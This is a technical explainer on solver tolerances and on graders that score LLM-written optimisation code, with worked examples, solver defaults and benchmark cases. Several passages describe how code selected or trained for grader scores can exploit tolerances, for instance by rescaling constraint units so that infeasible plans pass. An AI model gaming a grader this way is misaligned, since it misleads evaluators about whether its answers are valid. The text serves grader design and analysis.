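# Feasibility and integrality tolerances when grading the output of optimisation code

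## Optimisation problems, solvers and the programs that grade them

Mathematical optimisation means choosing the best option under limits, such as the cheapest set of delivery routes or the most profitable mix of products from a fixed stock of materials. Someone writes the problem as equations and inequalities, and a *solver*, a general-purpose program such as Gurobi or HiGHS, looks for the numbers that satisfy them and give the best result. Writing the equations takes training, so researchers have been testing whether large language models can turn a description in ordinary words into equations and code that calls a solver. These tests depend on a *grader*, a program that checks and scores each submitted answer. The score can also be used to train the models. *Right Answers, Costly Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists reinforcement learning on solver-verified rewards among the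 current methods for improving such models.

Solvers and graders both allow small errors, up to a limit called the *tolerance*. An answer that exceeds a limit in the problem by a millionth usually counts as keeping it, and a variable that should be 3 usually counts as 3 if it comes out slightly below 3. Ordinary computer arithmetic makes some tolerance necessary, but a tolerance also lets through answers that slightly break the rules of the problem, and such an answer can score higher than any answer that keeps them.

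### A problem with three variables

A workshop has 14 planks. A table takes 4 planks and earns £100, a bench takes 3 and earns £70, and a metre of shelving takes 1 and earns £21. The owner wants the most profitable plan.

```
maximise     100t + 70b + 21s
subject to   4t + 3b + s ≤ 14
             t, b, s ≥ 0
             t and b whole numbers
```

The *variables* are the number of tables t, the number of benches b and the metres of shelving s. The profit is the *objective*, and the lines under it are the *constraints*. A plan that satisfies every constraint is *feasible*. Shelving can be any length, so s may be fractional, but t and b must be whole numbers because tables and benches are sold whole.

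Take away the last line and what remains is a *linear program*: the objective and the constraints only add up variables multiplied by fixed numbers. With the last line it is a *mixed-integer program* (MIP), a problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *ORGEval*, give the general linear form as: minimise cᵀx subject to Ax ∘ b. Here x is the list of variables, some real and some whole, c holds their weights in the objective, each row of A with its entry in b makes one constraint, and ∘ stands for ≤, ≥ or = as the row requires. (To maximise profit, minimise its negative.)

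Dropping the whole-number requirement from a MIP gives its *relaxation*. In the workshop example, the optimum of the relaxation is to make 3.5 tables and nothing else, for £350. The owner can't use that plan. Rounding up to 4 tables takes 16 planks, two more than the workshop has, and rounding down to 3 leaves two planks idle. The best real plan is 3 tables and 2 metres of shelving, for £342. The relaxation allows every plan that the MIP allows and more, so its optimum can never be worse than the MIP's, and solvers rely heavily on this.

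### Branch and bound

The standard method for solving a MIP is *branch and bound*, which Gurobi's *Mixed Integer Programming Basics* outlines. The solver first solves the relaxation. If a variable that should be an integer has a fractional value in the solution, the solver splits the problem into two subproblems that exclude that value, then treats each in the same way.

For the workshop the first relaxation gives t = 3.5, so the solver splits into t ≤ 3 and t ≥ 4. Four tables need 16 planks, which rules out t ≥ 4. With t ≤ 3 the relaxation gives 3 tables and two thirds of a bench, worth £346.67, so the solver splits on b. With b = 0 it gets 3 tables and 2 metres of shelving for £342. This plan satisfies the whole-number requirement, so the solver stores it as the *incumbent*, the best answer so far. With b ≥ 1 the relaxation gives 2.75 tables and one bench for £345. That branch could still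 contain a plan worth more than £342, so the solver splits it on t. With t ≤ 2 it gets 2 tables and 2 benches for £340, which is worse than the incumbent. With t ≥ 3 it would need at least 15 planks for 3 tables and a bench, more than the workshop has. No branches remain, so £342 is proven optimal.

Throughout the search the solver also keeps a *dual bound*, a value that no truly feasible answer can beat. In a maximisation it is the highest value that any remaining branch could reach. In the workshop example it starts at £350 and drops to £346.67, then £345, and finally £342, where it equals the incumbent's value.

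On large problems the incumbent and the bound may take a very long time to meet. The usual remedy, described in Gurobi's *MIP Logging*, is to stop when the relative gap between them falls below a preset limit, the *MIP gap*. The solver then reports the answer as optimal. Suppose the limit is 2%, and a quick guess finds the £340 plan while the bound is still £346.67. The gap is 6.67/340, or 1.96%, so the solver stops and reports the plan as optimal, although its value is £2 below the optimum.

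The MIP gap and the constraint tolerances are easy to confuse because both are small numbers in a solver's settings, but loosening them has opposite effects on the score. A loose MIP gap lets the solver stop at a feasible answer that is worse than the optimum, whereas a loose constraint tolerance lets through infeasible answers that appear to beat it.

### Why some tolerance is necessary

The workshop's figures are small whole numbers, which a computer stores exactly. It has to round most decimal fractions, because it stores numbers in binary with about 16 significant decimal digits. For example, 0.1 has no finite binary form, much as 1/3 has no finite decimal form. According to *Floating-Point Arithmetic*, a chapter of the manual for the programming language Python, the computer stores 0.1 as 3602879701896397 / 2⁵⁵, which is slightly more than a tenth. These errors carry through addition,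 so Python prints the result of 0.1 + 0.2 as 0.30000000000000004.

Suppose a constraint limits a van's load to 0.3 tonnes, and a plan loads parcels of 0.1 and 0.2 tonnes. The plan is mathematically feasible, but a program that tests whether 0.1 + 0.2 ≤ 0.3 with no tolerance rejects it because the computed sum exceeds the limit by about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ tonnes.

The order of addition can also change the result. Gurobi's *Real Numbers are not Real* points out that adding 10⁻¹⁶ to 1 twice gives 1, while adding the two small numbers together first and then adding 1 gives a slightly larger number. Two correct checking programs can therefore disagree about the same answer. Rounding error also grows with the size of the numbers. In an example from Gurobi's support pages, 10¹⁰ + 10⁻⁷ is rounded to exactly 10¹⁰. A solver performs a very large number of these operations, and each may add a rounding error.

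Solvers test constraints approximately. According to *Tolerances and numerical issues*, a tutorial for the widely used modelling language JuMP, solvers treat the constraint 2x = 1 as |2x − 1| ≤ ε, where ε is a small tolerance that varies by solver. Similarly, they accept a value as a whole number if it is within a set distance of the nearest integer.

These tolerances are far larger than the error in a single addition. They are typically between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁴, compared with about 10⁻¹⁶ for the van. The extra room is useful to a solver because rounding errors build up over a long calculation and because, according to JuMP's documentation, tighter tolerances can greatly lengthen solution times. A grader needs less room because it only puts finished numbers into known formulas once, and the rounding error in that is tiny when the numbers are of moderate size. But a grader much stricter than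 the solver would also reject solutions that are off only by the solver's own tolerance, which is a fair reason to give the grader a similar tolerance.

### What the code hands to the grader

Model-written code can return an objective value, a full assignment of values to the variables, or a solver status, and many programs return more than one. Which of these a grader receives strongly affects what it can check.

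**An objective value** is a single number, 342 in the workshop example. The grader can only compare it with its *reference optimum*, the value it treats as the best possible. Wang and colleagues call this test execution accuracy. It is understandably popular, since two correct models of the same problem may use different variables and constraints, which makes them awkward to compare directly, but they should agree on the optimal value.

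The weakness is that a wrong model can also produce the correct optimal value. A program that leaves out benches altogether still finds 3 tables and 2 metres of shelving, reports £342, and passes, because the best plan contains no benches. If the workshop has a fifteenth plank, the true optimum becomes 3 tables and a bench for £370, but the faulty program reports £363. Wang and colleagues also object that models may agree on one set of data and differ on another. This does happen, though perhaps not often. *Automated Reformulation of Robust Optimization via Memory-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), which covers problems with uncertain data, audits 64 outputs from an unaided language model and finds three that matched the reference value with an incorrect mathematical model.

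The number a program prints may not match the solver's result. *OptArgus* (2026), a system for detecting errors in model-written optimisation code, has a category for programs that print a stale value, a value with its sign flipped, or one read from the wrong object. A grader that receives only the number cannot distinguish these errors from a modelling mistake, and it cannot check feasibility because it has no plan to check.

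**A full assignment**, such as t = 3, b = 0, s = 2, gives the grader much more information. The grader can put the values into its own copy of the constraints, find that 4·3 + 3·0 + 2 = 14 planks, check that t and b are whole, and calculate the profit. These checks don't depend on the model the code used. The part of the grader that does them is the *checker*, which applies the tolerances on constraints and whole numbers.

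*ConstraintBench* (Tso, Schmittou and colleagues, 2026) uses a grader of this kind for 200 tasks in which language models had to write out the plan directly, without a solver. The grader tests every constraint and recomputes the objective from the submitted variables, ignoring the value the model reports. Each of the six models tested misreported its own objective on 20 to 34 of the 200 tasks. In one case, GPT-5.2-pro gave a correct plan but put its value at 2.3 times the true figure.

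A feasible assignment of values to the variables does not prove that no better one exists. For a linear program, the solver can also return dual values, which let the grader check optimality with a little arithmetic. For a MIP, according to Gurobi's manual, there is no simple way to check that a returned answer is optimal, so the grader needs a reference optimum or a dual bound from another source. Tso and colleagues use values that Gurobi has proven optimal and count a feasible plan as optimal if it comes within 0.1% of them. They attribute plans that score slightly better than the proven optimum to floating-point arithmetic and count these as optimal too. That is reasonable, but a plan that exploited a constraint's tolerance would look the same.

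A **solver status** is the solver's report on how its run ended: OPTIMAL, INFEASIBLE (no answer satisfies the constraints), UNBOUNDED (the objective can improve without limit), or a notice that time ran out. If the problem has no feasible answer, the status is the only one of the three outputs that exists, so a grader has to use it. Otherwise the status is weak evidence, because it describes the model that the code gave the solver, which may not match the problem. For example, the workshop program without benches gets OPTIMAL with both 14 and 15 planks.

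Li and colleagues measured how often programs report OPTIMAL with the wrong objective value. They ran 11 language models on 561 tasks, for 6,171 outcomes, and counted an outcome as correct only if the status was OPTIMAL and the objective value matched the reference to within 10⁻⁶. Of the 4,602 programs that reported OPTIMAL, 338 (about 7%) had the wrong value. Grading on status alone would have ranked Claude Opus 4.6 above GPT-5.5 (478 OPTIMAL results against 470), although it had fewer correct answers (442 against 447). The failure rate can be far higher on hard problems. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), a survey, cites a test on problems composed of several parts, in which code from DeepSeek-V3.2 reached a feasible solver result 91.1% of the time but had the right formulation 0.5% of the time.

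Even when the model is right, the solver's status holds only to within its tolerances. In an example from JuMP, a minimisation over 8,192 variables has a true optimum of 0.8479. SCS, at its default settings, reported the problem solved with an objective of 0.000035, and no constraint was violated by more than about 0.00005. Most of the violations were variables that should have been zero or more but were very slightly negative. There were thousands of these, and together they lowered the objective almost to zero.

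### Where the best scores lie

Suppose that the workshop's checker accepts any plan that exceeds the plank limit by no more than 0.01. (This is much looser than a solver's tolerance, to keep the numbers readable.) It then accepts every feasible plan, plus those that need between 14 and 14.01 planks. One of these extra plans, 3 tables and 2.01 metres of shelving, scores £342.21. Branch and bound has already proven that no feasible plan earns more than £342, so the highest-scoring plan that the checker accepts is one the workshop cannot carry out.

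The example is ordinary. When the best plan uses up a limited resource, slightly more of that resource generally improves the objective slightly, so the plan with the best accepted score lies just outside the true feasible set. The gain is 0.06% here, but it can be enormous when many small violations add up, as in the SCS run.

Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling* calls this rim a "gray zone" and says that the solver will not explicitly search it. A solver may still end up there as a side effect of rounding. The same assurance does not apply to code that an outer process selects for its score. A program search that generates thousands of candidates and keeps the highest-scoring ones responds only to what the grader accepts, and so does a training run that rewards high-scoring code. If the best accepted scores belong to infeasible answers, such a process will favour the programs that produce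 them as soon as it comes across any, even if no one intended it to.

The effect of a tolerance depends largely on how the grader converts an objective value into a score. The test that Li and colleagues use requires the value to match the reference, so £342.21 would fail just as £341 would. A grader that gives a higher score for every improvement has no such limit, and open problems have no known optimum to serve as a reference. For these graders, the central questions are how much the permitted error can raise the score and whether code selected for its score ends up exploiting that error.

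## Absolute, relative and scaled limits on constraint violation

The excess that a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ permits depends on how the program measures the violation and on the constraint's units. If a constraint limits the number of planks a workshop uses, the tolerance may permit an excess of a millionth of a plank (absolute), a millionth of the workshop's whole stock (relative), or a millionth of a unit that the solver uses internally (scaled).

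### Absolute, relative and mixed tests

Most constraints in a linear model have the form a·x ≤ b. Here a·x is the sum of the variables multiplied by their coefficients, and b, the *right-hand side*, is the limit. (This b has nothing to do with the workshop's benches; in the plank constraint it is 14.) The violation is a·x − b when that is positive and zero otherwise. There are three common ways to compare it with a tolerance ε:

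```
absolute   a·x − b ≤ ε
relative   (a·x − b) / |b| ≤ ε
mixed      a·x − b ≤ ε (1 + |b|)
```

The absolute test measures the violation in the constraint's own units, and the relative test measures it as a share of the limit. The mixed test adds the two allowances together, so it behaves like the absolute test when b is small and like the relative test when b is large. With ε = 10⁻⁶, these are the largest violations that each test accepts:

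| Test | b = 0 | b = 1 | b = 10⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| Relative | 0 | 0.000001 | 1,000 |
| Mixed | 0.000001 | 0.000002 | about 1,000 |

A violation of half a millionth passes the absolute and mixed tests in every column. It fails the relative test at b = 0, where the division is undefined and a program has to treat any violation as too large. A violation of 1 fails the absolute test in every column. It fails the relative and mixed tests at b = 0 and b = 1 but passes both at b = 10⁹.

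When a constraint's bound is large, even correct answers can have trouble passing the absolute test. Near 10⁹, neighbouring floating-point numbers are about 10⁻⁷ apart, so a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ leaves room for only a few rounding errors. Near 10¹⁰, the spacing is about 2 × 10⁻⁶, which is wider than the tolerance. Gurobi, which uses absolute tests, warns that the solver may reject a truly optimal solution at this size. The same test is too loose for very small quantities. If a variable may only range from −10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁶, the tolerance is half the width of the range.

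The relative test works poorly when the right-hand side is zero, which is common. For instance, a depot cannot send out more than it receives, which gives out − in ≤ 0 however large the flows are. A checker can instead divide the violation by the size of the terms, here |out| + |in|. This makes sense numerically because rounding errors grow with the terms, but it makes the allowed violation depend on the submitted answer. Suppose goods can travel in a loop, out of the depot and back in, at no cost. If a plan circulates a billion units, the terms add up to two billion, and a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ allows the depot to ship 2,000 units it never received.

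Solvers for very large linear programs often apply a mixed test to all the constraints at once. PDLP, which is available in HiGHS, is a *first-order* method, meaning that it improves an answer through many quick steps that use only local slopes. According to HiGHS's *Feasibility and optimality*, PDLP's constraint test is ‖Ax − b‖₂ ≤ (1 + ‖b‖₂)ε, with ε = 10⁻⁷ by default. The bars stand for the square root of the sum of squares, so the left side combines all the violations and the right side combines all the limits.

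One large limit can therefore loosen all the others, even if it has no influence on the answer. For the workshop's relaxation, with only the plank constraint, the formula permits an error of 0.0000015 planks. Adding a constraint that shelving may not exceed a billion metres, which no plan comes near, raises the permitted error to about 100 planks. To guard against this, HiGHS rechecks PDLP's answers with a measure of b that covers only the constraints the answer meets almost exactly, and it may downgrade the status from optimal to unknown. A grader that uses the formula without this second check lacks that protection.

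### Default tolerances

The default constraint tolerances of the solvers in the table below differ by up to a factor of a thousand. The HiGHS values come from its *List of options*. The values for CPLEX, a commercial solver, come from IBM's *feasibility tolerance* and *integrality tolerance* pages. The SCS values come from the manual for its R version on the software archive CRAN.

| Solver | Constraints | Whole numbers | Kind of test on constraints |
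|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | absolute |
| CPLEX | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | absolute, on the scaled problem |
| HiGHS, linear programs | 10⁻⁷ | none needed | absolute for the simplex method, mixed for PDLP and interior-point methods |
| HiGHS, MIPs | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | absolute |
| SCS | 10⁻⁴ absolute, 10⁻⁴ relative | continuous problems only | mixed |

The integrality tolerances are all absolute: the permitted distance is the same whether the variable is 1 or 1,000,000.

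SCIP, a solver from the Zuse Institute Berlin, uses a relative limit. Its source file *scip_numerics.c*, by Achterberg, Berthold and colleagues, provides functions that test whether the relative difference between two values is within the feasibility tolerance. SCIP uses a separate threshold to determine when a sum of floating-point values counts as zero.

HiGHS has two rows because its MIP solver does not use the ordinary feasibility tolerance. It applies the MIP tolerance to both constraints and integrality, so a script that tightens the ordinary tolerance to 10⁻⁹ before solving a MIP still gets solutions that may violate constraints by up to 10⁻⁶.

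First-order solvers such as SCS and OSQP have much looser defaults. OSQP's *Solver settings* lists 10⁻³ for both the absolute and relative tolerances. A checker built around Gurobi's 10⁻⁶ may well reject answers from either solver at default settings.

### How the choice of units changes the limit

Multiplying both sides of a constraint by a positive number k does not change its mathematical meaning, but it divides the violation that an absolute tolerance permits, measured in the original units, by k. In an example from JuMP, the only solution to 10⁻⁸·x = 10⁻⁴ is x = 10,000, but a solver with a tolerance of 10⁻⁸ accepts any x between 9,999 and 10,001. If both sides are multiplied by 10⁸, the constraint becomes x = 10,000, and x may be off by only 10⁻⁸.

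The same thing can happen in a grader. Suppose the workshop's checker allows a violation of 0.01, as before, but its author has written the plank constraint in hundreds of planks:

```
0.04t + 0.03b + 0.01s ≤ 0.14
```

The tolerance is now one whole plank, so the checker accepts a plan for 3 tables and a bench, which needs 15 planks. The plan meets the whole-number requirement exactly.

When the grader relies on the solver's own report that the answer is feasible, the submitted program sets the units, because it defines the constraints that the solver tests. If the program states the plank limit in billions of planks, the solver receives coefficients of 4 × 10⁻⁹, 3 × 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁹ and a limit of 1.4 × 10⁻⁸. Taken at face value, Gurobi's default tolerance then amounts to 1,000 planks. By default, HiGHS treats any coefficient of 10⁻⁹ or less as zero, so shelving no longer uses any planks. CPLEX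 has a warning for constraints like this one, but it only helps if someone reads the log. IBM's *CPXMI_FEAS_TOL* gives the condition for the warning as a right-hand side no larger than the feasibility tolerance.

The units of a variable matter too, because solvers apply the tolerance to each variable's bounds. In an example from Gurobi, x must be at least 10⁶·y and y lies between 0 and 10, so no truly feasible x is negative. But the solver may accept y = −10⁻⁶, and then x can be as low as −1. If the modeller replaces y with y′ = 1,000y, the constraint becomes x ≥ 1,000y′ and the lowest acceptable x is about −0.001.

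Gurobi also shows that splitting the factor of a million into six steps of ten, each with its own constraint, doesn't fix the problem. The value of x can still reach −1, or about −1.11 if each of the six steps also misses by 10⁻⁶. A reviewer who only looks for large coefficients would miss this because the coefficients are now small.

The documentation for both Gurobi and JuMP recommends changing units when numbers become very large or very small, so an unusual unit is not in itself suspicious. JuMP's example is a power plant that costs $1.78 per watt, with a budget of $200 million. If the budget is in dollars and the tolerance is 10⁻⁸, the solver must respect the limit to a millionth of a cent. Expressing the budget in millions of dollars loosens the same tolerance to one cent and clearly gives the better model.

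### Scaling and presolve inside the solver

Many solvers scale the problem before solving it, multiplying rows and columns by constants to bring the coefficients closer together in size. They then convert the solution back to the original units, which is called *unscaling*. A violation within the tolerance on the scaled problem can exceed it after unscaling.

Suppose a user measures timber in millimetres and each plank is 2,000 mm long, so the constraint is 8,000t + 6,000b + 2,000s ≤ 28,000. If the solver divides the row by 2,000, it works with 4t + 3b + s ≤ 14, where it accepts an excess of 10⁻⁶. In the user's row that excess is 0.002 mm. A checker that tests the user's row with the same absolute tolerance of 10⁻⁶ rejects the answer, because the violation is 2,000 times the limit.

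CPLEX and Xpress both apply their feasibility tolerance to the scaled problem, according to AIMMS's *CPLEX Troubleshooting* and the documentation from FICO, the maker of Xpress. Xpress calculates its scaling from the coefficients, not the right-hand sides. Scaling can cancel out a program's odd choice of units, since a constraint written in billions of planks may end up as the same scaled row as one written in single planks. But Xpress does not scale integer variables, so their units remain the modeller's responsibility.

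ILOG's *Coping with an Ill-Conditioned Problem or Handling Unscaled Infeasibilities* explains that CPLEX, which ILOG owned before IBM did, checks the original problem for violations after solving and reports the largest one both before and after unscaling. According to the manual, violations after unscaling are rare and are associated with problems where a row's coefficients differ vastly in size. CPLEX has a special status for them, CPX_STAT_OPTIMAL_INFEAS, which means that an optimal solution exists "but with infeasibilities after unscaling". IBM also lists rounding as a cause, since it can leave a variable further from a whole number than the integrality tolerance allows.

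Code can easily overlook this status. In JuMP, the query for how the run ended returns OPTIMAL, and only a separate query about the answer returns INFEASIBLE_POINT. A grader that reads only the first gives credit for an answer that the solver has marked as infeasible. By default, OSQP reduces the risk by testing the unscaled problem.

*Presolve*, the stage in which a solver simplifies a model before the main calculation, can also change whether the model counts as feasible. Gurobi notes that when presolve fixes a variable at one of its bounds, the tolerance for that variable becomes zero. Suppose that x + y must equal −0.0000025, neither variable may be negative, and the tolerance is 10⁻⁶. No exact solution exists. Without presolve, the solver can set x and y to −0.0000008 each, which leaves the equation off by 0.0000009, so all three errors are within tolerance. If presolve fixes x at 0,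 y can be no lower than −0.000001 and the equation is off by at least 0.0000015, so the solver finds the model infeasible.

Gurobi uses a larger linear program, pilotnov, with 975 constraints and 2,172 variables, to show the effect of units. A script multiplies each variable's column by a random factor, which is equivalent to changing the variable's units, and adjusts its bounds to match. In exact arithmetic, every version has the same optimum.

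| Largest rescaling, up or down | Range of constraint coefficients | Iterations | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 6 × 10⁶ | 1,022 | 0.03 s | optimal, −4497.276 |
| 10³ | 3 × 10⁻⁹ to 9 × 10⁹ | 1,476 | 0.05 s | optimal, −4497.276 |
| 10⁷ | 4 × 10⁻¹³ to 9 × 10¹³ | 16,200 | 1.30 s | optimal, −4497.276, with a warning about violations |
| 10⁸ | 3 × 10⁻¹³ to 10¹⁵ | 488 | 0.01 s | "Infeasible or unbounded" |

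The run at 10⁷ is the most instructive for grading. Gurobi found the correct objective value, but only after translating the presolved answer back to the full model and running 12,023 extra iterations on it. It then warned in its log of an unscaled violation of 839,220 and a residual, the error left in the equations, of about 0.46. A grader that compares only objective values would pass this run, but one that checks the variables in the rescaled model would reject it by a wide margin. A unit in the rescaled model can be a ten-millionth of the original unit, so if the 839,220 refers to a variable's bound, the violation could be as little as 0.08 in the original units, which is still far above the tolerance.

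At 10⁸ the solver fails to solve a model that has a solution. Gurobi attributes this to fixed tolerances and the changed geometry of the problem, and states that it is not a bug. Lost coefficients may also have contributed. The log lists 13,054 non-zero coefficients for this version, three fewer than for the others, and Gurobi treats coefficients below 10⁻¹³ as zero. The rescaling probably pushed three of them below that threshold, which would have changed the problem slightly. The experiment covers one model, whose original form already triggers a warning about its coefficient range, so it doesn't establish how often this happens with ordinary models. But it does show that the choice of units alone can produce a wrong result for correct equations.

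### Why two solvers can disagree about one model

The smallest example is a model that requires both x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 10⁻¹⁰. No number satisfies both, yet x = 0 misses the second by only 10⁻¹⁰, well within every default in the table. A solver may therefore report the model as feasible or infeasible. Gurobi regards both results as legitimate, though it considers such conflicts highly unlikely in well-posed problems. To diagnose them, it first suggests tightening the tolerance to 10⁻⁹ and solving again. That settles many cases, but not this one, because the 10⁻¹⁰ gap is still smaller than the tolerance.

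Different default tolerances can also lead to different verdicts. If the second requirement is x ≥ 5 × 10⁻⁷, the best compromise is the halfway point, which violates each requirement by 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. This is within Gurobi's default tolerance but exceeds the default HiGHS uses for linear programs.

Even with a single tolerance, the outcome may depend on the route that the solver takes. Gurobi and JuMP both discuss the equation x + 10⁸·y = −1, with x and y both required to be zero or more. It has no true solution, since the left side cannot be negative. The simplex method, the standard algorithm for linear programs, sets some variables exactly at their bounds and calculates the rest from the equations. As IBM's *Simplex Feasibility Tolerance* explains, the tolerance applies to the calculated variables, because the others are on their bounds already. With one equation and two variables there are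 two ways to do this:

- Set y = 0 and calculate x = −1. The bound on x is broken by 1, so the model looks infeasible.
- Set x = 0 and calculate y = −10⁻⁸. The bound on y is broken by 10⁻⁸, so the model looks feasible.

When JuMP's developers ran the model in HiGHS, the solver reported it as infeasible, although the second point is within the solver's tolerance. The disagreement comes from the units. Substituting y′ = 10⁸·y turns the equation into x + y′ = −1. At least one of the equation and the two bounds must then be violated by at least 1/3, which no sensible tolerance would accept.

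A starting point supplied by the user can also change the reported status. JuMP gives an example in which y must be 0 or 1 and at most 0.5, while x must be at least 1 and at most 10⁶·y. The model is infeasible because y must be 0, which would require x to be at most 0. HiGHS reports this after presolve. But if the user supplies x = 1 and y = 10⁻⁶ as a starting point, HiGHS accepts it and reports the model as feasible. If a task's correct answer is "infeasible", a grader that compares solver statuses would pass a program without the starting point and fail one with it, even though both have the same constraints.

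## Objective values better than the proven optimum

The workshop's tolerance of 0.01 planks was worth £0.21, while errors of about 0.00005 in the SCS run accounted for almost the whole objective. The effects differ because the constraints have different *dual values*. A constraint's dual value, or shadow price, is the rate at which the optimum improves as that constraint is loosened. In a linear program, the dual values give an upper bound on how much a tolerance can improve the objective.

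### A ceiling for linear programs

In the workshop's relaxation, where the best plan is 3.5 tables for £350, the plank constraint has a dual value of £25, because each extra plank makes a quarter of a table. The bound b ≥ 0 has a dual value of £5, because a bench brings in £70 but uses planks that would earn £75 as tables, so relaxing the bound to b ≥ −1 would add £5 to the optimum. The bound s ≥ 0 has a dual value of £4 per metre of shelving. The bound t ≥ 0 has a dual value of zero, because the best plan already makes more than zero tables.

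Multiplying each constraint by its dual value and adding up gives back the objective:

```
100t + 70b + 21s  =  25 (4t + 3b + s)  +  5 (−b)  +  4 (−s)
```

In a feasible plan the first bracket is at most 14 and the other two are at most 0, so no feasible plan earns more than 25 × 14 = £350. This way of capping the objective is called *weak duality*. If a checker allows every constraint to be violated by up to ε, the brackets can reach 14 + ε, ε and ε, and the cap rises to 350 + 34ε. For ε = 0.01 the cap is £350.34, and a plan of 3.5125 tables, −0.01 benches and −0.01 metres of shelving earns exactly this amount.

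The general proof has the same steps. Write every constraint, including the bounds on variables, as aᵢ·x ≤ bᵢ, and let v be the optimum of maximising c·x. Duality theory guarantees multipliers yᵢ ≥ 0, the dual values, for which Σ yᵢaᵢ = c and Σ yᵢbᵢ = v. Any x that breaks each constraint by at most ε then satisfies

```
c·x  =  Σ yᵢ (aᵢ·x)  ≤  Σ yᵢ (bᵢ + ε)  =  v + ε Σ yᵢ
```

A tolerance of ε on each constraint can improve the objective by at most ε times the sum of the absolute dual values |yᵢ|, whether the problem is a maximisation or a minimisation. The sum uses absolute values because an equality can be violated in either direction and its dual value can have either sign.

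The proof requires a linear problem with a finite optimum, and the sum must include every constraint, including the bounds on variables. Leaving out the bounds is an easy mistake, and in the SCS example it would hide nearly all of the effect. The tolerance must also be absolute and in the same units as the dual values. If the tolerances differ, each dual value is multiplied by its own εᵢ, so a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁶ on a limit of 10⁹ enters the sum as 1,000. In the earlier checker that counts planks in hundreds, the dual value is £2,500 per hundred planks, so a tolerance of 0.01 on that constraint alone can improve the objective by up to £25.

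The ceiling on how much a tolerance can improve the objective holds for a tolerance of any size. It follows from an inequality that Li and Hai (2026) use to test solver output in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*. If a minimisation has limits b, optimum v(b) and optimal dual values y, changing the limits to b′ gives an optimum of at least v(b) + y·(b′ − b). Li and Hai point out that this holds for any optimal set of dual values. Where there are several sets, the one with the smallest total gives the tightest ceiling.

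### Why the ceiling fails for whole numbers

Suppose the workshop's stock is recorded as 14.9999 planks, perhaps after a unit conversion. The best feasible plan is 3 tables and 2.9999 metres of shelving, which earn just under £363. A checker with a tolerance of 0.0001 also accepts plans that need 15 planks, such as 3 tables and a bench, which earn £370. The gain is about £7, or 70,000 times the tolerance. The gain estimated from the relaxation's dual values would have been at most £34 × 0.0001, about a third of a penny.

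The ceiling fails because the optimum of a MIP can jump. In a linear program, a slightly larger stock improves the plan slightly, but here it makes a different combination of tables and benches feasible. Li and Hai restrict one of their tests to relaxations because the test relies on convexity, and the optimum of a MIP is not a convex function of its limits.

The relaxation still gives a weaker upper bound. Every plan that the checker accepts satisfies the relaxation's constraints to within ε, so its value can't exceed the relaxation's optimum plus 34ε, or about £375 in this example. This bound holds for any integrality tolerance, because the relaxation already permits fractions, so it also covers the leakage through big-M constraints that a later section describes. It is often loose, though, since the relaxation's optimum may be far above the MIP's.

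Fixing the whole-number variables leaves a linear program in the others. With the plan fixed at 3 tables and no benches, an extra plank is worth £21 as shelving, which accounts for the £0.21 gained at a tolerance of 0.01. This calculation only covers plans with the same whole numbers, so it would have missed the £7 jump.

### Benchmark results "better" than the optimum

Researchers in evolutionary computation met this problem long before language models wrote optimisation code. Their methods keep a population of candidate answers and vary the best ones, and almost never satisfy an equation exactly. *Problem Definitions and Evaluation Criteria for the CEC 2006 Special Session* (Liang, Runarsson and colleagues, 2006) sets out 24 test problems for comparing these methods. Inequalities must hold as written, but an equation h(x) = 0 counts as satisfied if |h(x)| is at most 0.0001.

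Problem g11 is small enough to solve by hand: minimise x₁² + (x₂ − 1)² subject to x₂ = x₁². Let the equation be off by δ, so that x₁² = x₂ − δ. The objective becomes

```
x₂ − δ + (x₂ − 1)²  =  (x₂ − 1/2)² + 3/4 − δ
```

For any δ, the best x₂ is 1/2, which gives an objective value of 0.75 − δ. The true optimum is 0.75, the value listed in Kyoto University's *Test problems for Constrained Global Optimization*. With δ = 0.0001, the objective value is 0.7499, and x₁ moves only from 0.70711 to 0.70704. Liang and colleagues list 0.7499 as the optimum, so their reference value already includes the whole tolerance.

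The size of the gain varies widely across the test set. The four problems below are all minimisations, each with at least one equality constraint. The strict value is the true optimum for the first three problems. For g23, it is the objective value of a plan that satisfies every constraint exactly.

| Problem | Strict value | Listed optimum | Difference | Difference ÷ tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
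| g11 | 0.75 | 0.7499 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| g03 | −1 | −1.0005 | 0.0005 | 5 |
| g05 | 5126.4981 | 5126.4967 | 0.0014 | 14 |
| g23 | −400 | −400.0551 | 0.0551 | 551 |

In g03 the squares of ten variables must sum to 1, and the objective is minus a constant times their product. If the squares sum to 1.0001, the product grows by a factor of 1.0001⁵, or about 1.0005. Most of the gain in g23 comes from one equation, which has coefficients of 0.03 and 0.01 on two inputs. An error of 0.0001 in that equation lets the plan replace 0.005 units of an input that costs 16 per unit with one that costs 6, which saves 0.05.

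The competition counted a run as successful if it found an accepted answer within 0.0001 of the listed optimum. In g03 the best strictly feasible answer is 0.0005 worse than the listed optimum, so a method that solved the problem exactly would have failed, while one that exploited the tolerance passed. The same is true of g05. The violation measure that entrants had to report would not have distinguished the two methods, because it sets any equation error within the tolerance to zero.

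Bagheri, Konen and Bäck (2018), in *How to Solve the Dilemma of Margin-Based Equality Handling Methods*, observe that most solvers assume the 0.0001 margin and so often report objectives better than the optimum on problems with equality constraints. The error measured against the strict optimum is then negative, which they call "not very logical". They ran differential evolution, a standard population method, 30 times on each of several problems with two margins. With a margin of 10⁻⁴, its median result was 0.7499 on g11 and 5126.4967 on g05. With a margin of 10⁻⁸, the results were 0.7500 and 5126.4981, which match the true optima to four decimals.

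They don't think there is a single right answer to whether a better objective justifies a larger violation, since improving the objective and reducing the violation are separate goals. They recommend publishing a set of solutions that shows the trade-off. An earlier paper, *Equality Constraint Handling for Surrogate-Assisted Constrained Optimization* by Bagheri, Konen and Bäck, combines the two into a single error, the absolute distance from the true optimum plus the largest violation. On g11, the answer 0.7499 has an error of 0.0002, and a strictly feasible answer of 0.7501 has an error of 0.0001. This ranking is sensible, but the sum adds quantities in different units, so rewriting an equation in other units can change the ranking.

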